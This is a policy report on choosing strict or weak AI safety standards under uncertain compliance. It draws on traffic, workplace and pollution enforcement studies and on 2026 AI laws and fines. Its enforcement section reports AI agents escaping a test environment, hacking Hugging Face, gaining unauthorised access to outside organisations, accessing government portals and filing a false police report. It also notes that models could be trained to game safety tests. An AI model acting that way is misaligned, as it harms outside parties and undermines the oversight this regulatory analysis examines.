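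The gap might also grow. *Effects of the 65 MPH Speed Limit on Injury Morbidity and Mortality* (2015) expects speeds to vary more under a higher limit, partly because some drivers prefer to stay at 55, though it notes that researchers don't fully understand how speed limits affect this variation. If compliers and violators endanger one another by behaving differently, a weaker standard that everyone obeys has an advantage that average safety doesn't capture. This argument depends on cars sharing a road, so it may apply little to industries whose firms operate separately.

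### Later increases in speed limits

States raised their speed limits further after Congress abolished the national maximum in 1995. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared death rates across states from 1993 to 2017. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and other freeways and a 2.8% higher rate on other roads. Farmer estimated that the increases led to 36,760 additional deaths.

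About 23,000 of those deaths were on other roads, the opposite of what Lave and Elias predicted. But this part of the estimate is the least certain, because Farmer used each state's highest limit and did not track changes on slower roads. He also could not account for differences between states in road improvements, safety campaigns and some driving laws.

Farmer's study does not directly test the argument about police time. Once the national limit was gone, states no longer had to show the federal government that drivers were obeying it, so raising the limit would have freed fewer officers. The 1987 change may still have released some police for better uses. But more studies find that deaths rose, and those studies cover a longer period, so on harm alone the evidence favours the stricter limits.

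Higher speeds save time, so the stricter limits did not necessarily have a greater net benefit. Driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reasoned that the states that adopted the higher limit must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost.

### Workplace safety inspections

When enforcement is very weak, relaxing a standard may not increase compliance. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) examined the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces rules for workplaces. OSHA carried out fewer than 70,000 inspections a year, so a typical business could expect to be inspected less than once every 200 years. Even after allowing for the number of workers at each site, the average was one inspection every 34 years.

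Inspectors found fewer than two violations per inspection on average, and the average penalty was $57 per violation. At a workplace that OSHA inspected every 34 years, the expected penalty was therefore less than $4 a year. If a strict rule cost $1,000 a year to follow and a weaker one $500, a firm that cared only about these penalties would ignore both. To get such firms to comply by relaxing the rule, OSHA would have had to make it almost free to follow.

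Firms had much stronger reasons than penalties to prevent accidents. Penalties totaled about $6 million a year, while employers paid more than $10 billion in workers' compensation premiums. Viscusi also estimated that workers received $69 billion in extra wages for dangerous jobs. Firms might therefore have provided a lot of safety whatever the rules said, as in the models where violators still provide some safety. These other incentives also make it hard to tell from injury rates how much difference a rule has made.

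Some of OSHA's rules would have prevented few injuries even with full compliance. The agency's detailed requirements applied to only 15% of machines. In a review, OSHA attributed one-sixth of deaths in oil and gas drilling to equipment and facilities and more than half to workers' operating procedures. Viscusi argued that OSHA should therefore emphasize training more. A stricter or weaker equipment rule would have had little effect on most of these deaths.

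Viscusi concluded that enforcement had not been a success, but later evidence on inspections is more encouraging. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no sign of lost jobs. Because the selection was random, this is strong evidence that inspections can improve safety. It is weaker evidence about firms that inspectors never visit, which were the great majority in Viscusi's study.

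### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat also left the standard unchanged and varied enforcement. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, which gave the auditors a reason to report good results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a different system in a study of 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

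Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and these more honest audits led factories to reduce their pollution even though the standard stayed the same.

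Adding inspections alone achieved much less. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at a random group of Gujarat factories, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were random, whereas officials normally concentrated on the factories they expected to pollute most. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

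These results fit Heyes's advice to improve the quality of inspections before increasing their number. They also weaken the case for relaxing a standard whenever many firms violate it, since better information may reduce violations even if the standard stays the same. But neither experiment shows whether the Gujarat limits were too strict, because every factory faced the same limits throughout.

### From drivers and factories to AI developers

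Only some of these studies changed the standard, and those that did could not fully control enforcement.

| Study | What changed | Enforcement | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Tighter NOx limits | Weak throughout | On-road violations | More violations |
| Reynaert | New carbon dioxide limit | Weak throughout | Simulated on-road emissions | 5% lower, against a target of 18% |
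| Lave and Elias | Higher speed limit | Police may have moved | Deaths on all roads | Death rate 3.4–5.1% lower |
| Farmer | Higher speed limits | Not measured | Deaths by type of road | Death rates 2.8–8.5% higher per 5 mph |
| Duflo and colleagues (2013) | Auditors' incentives | Changed at random | Factory pollution | Lower pollution |
| Duflo and colleagues (2018) | More inspections | Changed at random | Factory compliance | Slightly higher compliance |

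The evidence that strict standards increase violations is stronger than the evidence that weaker ones reduce harm. Lave and Elias provide the most direct support for the claim that weaker standards reduce harm, but Greenstone's reply removes much of its basis. The theory could still hold, because none of these studies measured what happens when violators face a lump-sum penalty and provide no safety at all.

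AI developers resemble carmakers more than they resemble drivers or factories. They are both large companies that compete to sell complex products, and customers cannot easily check how much a car pollutes. Carmakers learned to pass regulators' emissions tests without cutting pollution as much on the road. An AI developer might similarly train a model to do well on a known safety test. Speeding, by contrast, is easy to measure, so a low speed limit may restrain drivers better than a strict testing rule restrains developers.

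In an industry with only a few firms, violators may also coordinate. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned up emissions. A handful of AI developers might be able to make a similar agreement, which would be very hard for thousands of factories. If the developers all fell short of the standard together, none would lose business to a more careful rival or have a reason to report the others.

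A small number of firms also makes enforcement easier. OSHA could not visit every American workplace, but a regulator could inspect ten AI developers every year. With inspection almost certain, compliance would depend mostly on how much inspectors could find and how heavily the regulator could punish violations.

Researchers would find it much harder to learn from experience with AI standards. Traffic deaths are frequent enough to compare across states and years, whereas a catastrophe might never happen under either of two standards, even if one were much more dangerous. If there were only ten developers, one company's decision would change the compliance rate by ten percentage points, so that company's circumstances could easily hide the effect of a new rule.

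The Gujarat audits may therefore be more useful to AI regulators than any of the estimates about stringency. The White House accord calls for an external auditor. If each company can choose and pay its own auditor, those auditors will have the same reason to report good results as the ones in Gujarat did.

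## How far do AI developers comply with safety rules today?

Nobody knows what share of AI developers comply with safety rules. The main binding laws are too new to have produced a compliance record, and by December 2026 only California's and the European Union's were in force. Researchers have measured compliance with a city hiring law and with voluntary promises, but they often couldn't tell whether a company had broken a rule or had just not published evidence that it complied.

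### The laws in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws that cover almost the same companies. The laws apply to developers that train "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and impose the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and must publish their risk assessments when they release a new model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists further duties. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using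 their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Attorney General can sue violators, but no outside auditor has to check what developers report. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to hire one.

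New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new state office called DIGIT. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) says developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The public can report suspected incidents too, so the office won't depend entirely on developers for information.

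Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028 as the starting date for audits, frameworks and incident reports. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance starts a year earlier. Developers will hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law includes standards to keep auditors free from financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, but an auditor that wants to be hired again may still be reluctant to fail a client.

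The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks, use outside experts to test the models, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

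| Law | Who checks | Maximum fine | How the fine grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Emergency office receives reports; Attorney General enforces | $1m per violation | With severity, up to the maximum |
| New York's RAISE Act | DIGIT; Attorney General enforces | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Higher maximum for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Private auditors from 2028; Attorney General enforces | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Higher maximum for repeat violations |
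| EU AI Act | AI Office | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | With gravity and duration, up to the maximum |

None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each developer decides which risks trigger which safeguards, and the state mostly requires it to publish those decisions and act on them. Developers therefore largely choose how strict their own standards are. The EU's duty to reduce risk is closer to a safety standard as this report has used the term so far, although developers still have considerable freedom in how they meet it.

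### Fines compared with revenue

The maximum fines in the state laws are very small relative to the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $3 million in about 80 minutes. A $3 million fine would be 0.6% of a year's revenue even for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the heaviest duties.

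The EU can fine developers far more. Its limits are €15 million and 3% of turnover, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* confirms that the higher one applies. The percentage therefore sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. On revenue of $20 billion, that maximum is $600 million, 200 times the highest state fine for a single violation.

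Suppose a required test delays a model's release, and each day of delay costs the developer $5 million. If the developer cared only about profit and the worst outcome was a single state fine of $1 million, it would skip even a one-day test, even if it was certain to be caught. If it faced a 10% chance of the full European fine, its expected penalty would be $60 million, so it would accept a delay of up to 12 days.

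Courts could narrow this gap by counting violations separately. If a developer failed to file 20 reports in New York and courts counted each one as a violation, it could owe up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19, or $58 million in total. How courts count violations could affect the total penalty more than the maximum for each violation does.

The low maximums also affect how violators behave. SB 53 makes the fine depend on the severity of the violation but caps it at $1 million, so for serious violations the state fines are close to lump-sum penalties. The EU's fines can rise much further with severity, but it is unknown whether they will, because the Commission hasn't yet imposed one on a developer of general-purpose models.

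A developer may fear other consequences more than the fine. Losing access to the European market would probably cost a large developer more than 3% of its turnover. Illinois can publish a list of compliant developers, and a developer missing from it could lose customers.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

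The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model, also during tests, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office sent both companies more questions in November. On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month.

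It is unclear whether either company broke the Act. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, a developer could cause a serious incident during testing and still be fully compliant, so we could learn little from the compliance rate about one of the most dangerous stages of development.

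California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called this a public nuisance, in breach of a law against unfair or fraudulent practices by any kind of business. If the state can win large penalties under such laws, a developer's expected penalty is higher than the maximum in SB 53 suggests.

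The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each an information demand of more than 50 pages, and then ordered Anthropic executives to testify. By early November it had not announced formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). New York has also prepared to enforce its law before it takes effect, with its Attorney General announcing a dedicated AI unit in November, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports.

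None of these cases had led to a fine by early December. They show that regulators will act after a well-known incident, but not how likely they are to discover a violation that causes no incident. If a developer skips a test and no accident follows, there is no victim, such as a hacked company, to complain. The expected penalty could therefore be high for conduct that causes visible harm and close to zero for conduct that only raises the risk of harm.

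### Frameworks that developers write themselves

When a law holds developers to their own promises, a more demanding promise is easier to break. Suppose two developers each run six safety tests on a new model. One promised eight tests in its safety framework and the other promised five. Their models are equally well tested, but only the first developer has violated its framework. That developer can comply next time by running two more tests or promising two fewer.

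A developer can usually comply more easily by promising less, and SB 53 allows this. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. Developers could therefore reach full compliance by weakening their frameworks, without making any model safer. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection to treaties with high compliance and modest terms.

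Developers do face some pressure to write strong frameworks, because customers, employees and journalists can read them and criticise weak ones. New York will also have a research centre at Binghamton University that reviews frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the state seems to have limited power to punish a developer whose framework is honest but weak. The Attorney General can sue large developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which reproduces the governor's announcement.

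Vague wording also protects a developer. An auditor can check a promise to run eight named tests but would struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a related complaint about Illinois's audits from the industry group TechNet, which told lawmakers that without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." Developers could partly answer that objection by writing precise frameworks, but this would also make their own violations easier to prove.

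In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of the best-known AI safety promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version removed this unconditional pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

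Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve without cooperation from the rest of the industry.

SB 53, which would have made the old pledge legally binding, had taken effect less than two months earlier, but this timing is not evidence that the law caused the change. A long pause would probably cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine, so the fine alone would have given it little reason to keep the pledge or to drop it. A few months later, Anthropic supported SB 315, even though that law will have auditors check whether developers follow their frameworks. That support is only weak evidence that Anthropic was unconcerned about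 legal exposure, since it had already removed the pledge.

If Anthropic kept developing a model without adequate safeguards because its rivals were close behind, an auditor would have found it in violation of its old policy but might find it compliant with the new one. The change makes Anthropic less safe only if it would have paused under the old policy, which nobody can observe.

### Studies of compliance

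Compliance with an AI law is best documented in hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an annual bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

An employer that doesn't use such a tool has no duty to publish anything, and employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software counts as one. The students could not see which software each employer used, so the missing audits don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be about 5% if the law covered all 391, but 100% if it covered only the 18 that published one. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases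 where an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If each was at a different company, more than half of the companies may have violated the law, compared with the agency's figure of 3%. The auditors treated missing evidence only as a reason for suspicion, so the true number could be lower. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's complaint line were misdirected, so an agency that waits for complaints would have missed many complaints.

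*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration, using only the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files an attacker would need to copy a model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

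In this study, a company that published no evidence of a practice got no credit for it. This measures transparency reasonably well, but it may badly understate security, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. The 17% could mean that most companies protect their models poorly or that they disclose little about their protections.

Reviews of published frameworks measure what developers promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A practice that a company follows but leaves out of its framework would not count. The low scores suggest that developers promise much less than those industries expect, but a low-scoring developer could still be keeping every promise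 it made.

The European requests for information give a clearer measure of compliance, because the duty was to publish something. If the Act covers a company, a missing summary of training data is direct evidence of a violation. The true number of violators may be well above 30, since the requests went only to companies that had also stayed out of informal talks. But it is unclear how many companies the Act covers, so the figure can't be turned into a compliance rate. The figure also measures only paperwork, and a company that fails to publish a summary may still test its models carefully.

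| Evidence | Finding | Treatment of missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 18 of 391 employers published an audit | Unknown whether it is a violation |
| State Comptroller | At least 17 potential violations among 32 companies; the city found one | Possible violation |
| Wang and colleagues | Average score just over half | No credit |
| Stelling and colleagues | Scores of 8–35% | No credit |
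| EU requests for information | More than 30 companies without a summary | Likely violation, if the Act applies |

These studies can't be combined into one estimate, because they cover different companies and duties and treat missing evidence differently.

### Violations that surface late

Regulators may not learn of an incident until months after it happens. OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the company didn't report this to the Australian government until September. A regulator that reviewed OpenAI's record in July or August would have missed the incident.

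OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disclosure followed a review of unanticipated behaviour by the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Infobae reports that an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company disclosed only in the autumn.

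These delays do not necessarily break the new reporting rules. The state laws cover only critical safety incidents, and unauthorised access to a website may not qualify. The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred. In New York, a developer that took three months to notice an incident could still comply by reporting it within 72 hours of finding out. A developer that monitors its models poorly therefore has to report fewer incidents and can report them later.

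Developers may not know what their systems have done. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing.

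Most of the economic models assume that violations are deliberate, but a penalty can't make a developer report something it hasn't noticed. A large penalty for incidents may even discourage the developer from looking for them if the penalty for poor monitoring is small. Self-reporting would then give the regulator less information than Kaplow and Shavell's analysis suggests.

Late discovery also makes recent compliance look better than it is. If incidents happen evenly through the year and each takes three months to discover, a count at the end of December misses a quarter of that year's incidents. A regulator who compared the first three months under a new standard with the previous year would see an improvement even if compliance had not changed.

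### How well the theory fits AI

Several conditions that favour a weaker standard appear to hold for AI. The maximum fines under the state laws are low compared with the largest developers' revenue. Competition also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, judging from Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge. Regulators depend heavily on developers for information, which can be late or incomplete, so a stricter standard might lead developers to conceal more.

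The most important condition is that violators provide no safety at all, which looks doubtful for the leading developers. OpenAI was testing its models in an isolated environment when they attacked Hugging Face. The environment failed, and California alleges that it was obviously inadequate, but using one is closer to partial compliance than to ignoring safety. Less prominent developers may behave differently. The companies that published no training-data summary and stayed out of talks with the AI Office look more like the violators in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model, though only on a transparency rule.

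The other conditions are mostly unmeasured. There are no public data on each developer's cost of meeting a given safety standard, so we can't tell whether costs are clustered or spread out. The chance that a regulator detects a quiet violation is also unknown. Nor has anyone observed the same developers under a weaker and a stricter version of the same rule with similar enforcement. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one may eventually allow a small comparison. But many companies will have to meet both, and a company that has already prepared a report for New York can easily send it to California too.

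## How should a standard be chosen when compliance is unknown?

A regulator that doesn't know the compliance rate can weight each possible rate by how likely it is. Suppose again that five developers each have a 2% annual chance of causing a catastrophe if they violate the standard, 0.5% if they meet the weak one and 0.1% if they meet the strict one. All five would meet the weak standard, but compliance with the strict one is equally likely to be 95% or 40%. Adding up the developers' risks gives these totals:

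| Policy | Risk if strict compliance is 95% | Risk if strict compliance is 40% | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak standard | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Strict standard | 1.0% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Learn the rate, then choose | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

If the regulator has to choose now, the weak standard is safer because the average of the possible compliance rates is 67.5%, below the break-even rate of 79%. Only the average matters, because total risk falls in proportion to the compliance rate, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour the weak standard. The strict standard would be safer if the regulator put the chance of 95% compliance above about 71%.

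### Verification before tightening

Learning the compliance rate before choosing a standard reduces expected risk by about 0.8 percentage points compared with the weak standard. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, this reduction is worth about $760 million a year, before subtracting the extra cost of meeting the strict standard.

Inaccurate audits help much less. If an audit identifies the true compliance rate 80% of the time, and the regulator tightens the standard only after a favourable result, expected risk is about 2.3%. An audit that is right only 70% of the time doesn't help at all, because even a favourable result leaves the chance of high compliance just below the 71% needed to justify tightening. The New York City agency found one violation where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones, so its checks could not have supported a decision like this.

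A regulator also can't observe compliance with a rule that isn't yet in force. Full compliance with the weak standard is little evidence of how many developers would comply with the strict one, because developers with similar costs might all stop complying at the same level of strictness. The regulator could instead audit what developers already do and what further safety would cost them, or impose the strict standard for a trial year.

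In the example, a trial raises expected risk to 3.6% for a year and lowers it to 1.7% afterwards, so it reduces total risk by the end of the third year. The trial works only if inspectors can measure compliance within the year and the regulator is willing to relax the standard again. The regulator can't rely on accidents to reveal low compliance, because even with 40% compliance there is about a 94% chance that no catastrophe happens during the trial.

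### Scheduled tightening

A regulator can announce that a standard will become stricter on a fixed date, which gives developers time to build or buy safety tools. Tightening the standard in small steps may also preserve compliance where a sudden change would not, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

To keep to a realistic schedule, the regulator has to know what developers will be able to do by each date. The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut emissions drastically, but let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency assessed technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the standards.

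A provision like this protects firms from an impossible deadline, but it also gives them a reason to say the deadline is impossible. If every developer expects a delay, perhaps none will prepare, and the regulator would then have to choose between granting the delay and accepting widespread violations.

Making the next tightening depend on compliance can also backfire. Suppose the weak standard costs a developer $10 million a year, the strict one costs $25 million and the expected penalty is $30 million, so the developer would obey either. If one violation of the weak standard postpones tightening for three years, the developer can pay $30 million in the first year and $10 million in each of the next two, for a total of $50 million, compared with $75 million for three years under the strict standard. Tying tightening to independent evidence about costs would give developers less reason to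 violate the current standard.

### Tiers by capability or size

The regulator could also apply the strict standard only to the developers that pose the most risk. In the earlier example, where two of five developers accounted for most of the risk, the regulator would need to learn how likely only those two were to comply, and could inspect them closely.

It is hard to find a measure that identifies the riskiest developers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) reviews the measures that lawmakers have used. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million, so only well-funded firms could cross California's threshold.

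As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will cross a compute threshold too. California's vetoed SB 1047 tried to prevent this by also requiring that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. But a cost threshold can exempt dangerous models as prices fall. A model that costs $150 million to train would be covered, but an identical model trained after the price of computing had halved would be exempt.

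Training computation has also become a less reliable guide to ability for newer kinds of AI, such as reasoning models. O'Keefe and Frazier note that some recent proposals instead base the threshold on a company's total spending on AI research or computing. Spending is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to how dangerous its models are. A developer just below any threshold has a reason to stay there.

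### A strict rule with graduated penalties

A graduated penalty makes the choice less sensitive to the compliance rate, because violators have a reason to provide some safety. In the uncertain case above, if compliance rates stay the same, the strict standard becomes safer than the weak one once each violator's risk falls from 2% to below about 1.3%, a reduction of about a third.

If the penalty rises with the size of the shortfall, the regulator has to measure how far each developer falls short, not just whether it does. This approach can fail if the law caps the penalty or developers can fake their test results. It also does little where partial safeguards hardly reduce risk, as with security that stops amateurs but not a hostile state.

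### Targeting past violators

A regulator can also get more compliance from a limited penalty by inspecting past violators more often. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though agencies seldom punished violations. Heyes reports that Connecticut authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221 each.

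In Harrington's model, firms start in a group with few inspections and light penalties. If an inspector finds a violation, the firm moves to a target group with more inspections and heavier penalties. It can return only after an inspector finds it in compliance. A firm in the target group therefore has reason to comply both to avoid a fine and to return to the first group.

In one version of Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, for example, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round. Participants in the ordinary group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the target group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the target group was therefore 150, less than the cost of complying.

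Participants who passed an inspection in the target group had a 90% chance of leaving it, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. Always violating in the target group would cost an expected 1,500 over the rest of the game, while complying there and violating in the ordinary group would cost about 880. A participant who followed the second strategy would comply in about 31% of rounds, the ones spent in the target group. If the regulator had kept everyone in the target group permanently, the same participant would never have complied, and the regulator would have made 50 inspections per 100 rounds instead of about 29.

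Real participants complied 63% of the time in the target group and 11% of the time outside it. When those in the target group had only a 10% chance of leaving it after a successful inspection, their compliance fell to 51%. The prospect of leaving therefore increased compliance.

The EPA uses a similar system for air pollution, which *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies. An earlier version of the paper (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that the agency designated a high-priority violator after a leak in 2011. The agency doubled the fine for another release the next year, and the refinery lost the designation only after investing twice in pollution control. The published version estimates that ending this kind of enforcement would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage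 constant. These estimates come from simulations based on a model of plants' costs, but they suggest that targeting can make a large difference.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, showed that targeting has no advantage when the regulator wants everyone to comply all the time, because ordinary penalties must then be enough to make firms comply before they enter the target group. If all five developers behaved like the firm that complies 31% of the time, the strict standard would leave an annual risk of about 7%, compared with the 2.5% from the weak standard.

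Friesen also proposed a version that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, inspects only that group and releases firms that pass. The scheme saves money when partial compliance is acceptable, but it isn't feasible when compliance is very expensive or the desired compliance rate is high.

The regulator must also know roughly what compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Inspection errors are another problem. Permanently targeting repeat offenders can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up being targeted.

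Private lawsuits can also weaken targeting. Heyes points out that the agency deliberately lets some violators go unpunished to give firms a reason to leave the target group. If private groups sue those violators, firms gain less by leaving. More generally, *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) finds that the largest possible sanction may not be best when regulators reward good records and firms can stay out of the regulated activity.

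Saving on inspections matters little for AI because there are few leading developers. Targeting would be more useful for compensating for low caps on fines, since closer scrutiny burdens a developer even when a fine does not.

### The case for a strict rule that some developers will break

A strict standard may be worth keeping despite violations if it makes safety cheaper. Equitable Growth (2016) describes the 1970 Clean Air Act as probably the most famous American example of a "technology-forcing" law, which sets a standard no existing technology can meet and lets firms work out how to meet it. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) credits the resulting car standards with the introduction of the catalytic converter in 1975, and says patenting surged each time the standards tightened.

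The example supports strict standards for cars better than strict standards in general. Most American cities still violated federal air quality standards in the summer of 1977. Patents also measure inventive activity rather than lower costs, and a firm that expects to ignore a standard has little reason to buy the technology needed to meet it.

Even if innovation follows, the regulator must accept more risk until it arrives. In the five-developer example, suppose expected risk under the strict standard stays at 3.6% for three years, and then cheaper tools raise compliance to 95%. Compared with the weak standard, the strict standard adds about 3.3 percentage points of risk over those three years and removes about 1.5 points a year afterwards. Its total risk falls below the weak standard's after a little over five years, assuming the weak standard would not have produced the same tools.

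A strict standard can also affect what courts expect of developers. American courts often treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a developer that escapes the regulator might still have to pay its victims. Under a weak standard, a developer could argue that it had done what the law required. Meeting the strict standard reduces a violator's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe would leave the developer owing $2 billion in damages, compliance reduces its expected damages by $38 million, more than the $25 million that compliance costs. But a start-up with only $200 million in assets would save at most $3.8 million.

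A weak standard may be hard to tighten later, because developers will have built their procedures around it and may resist paying for new ones. But a strict standard can also become entrenched. O'Keefe and Frazier note that people who favour less regulation worry that early rules will protect existing companies and commit the industry to particular technologies.

However, a rule that developers openly ignore can damage the regulator's reputation. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. If plants respond this strongly to another plant's fine, they may also comply less when they see many violators go unpunished.

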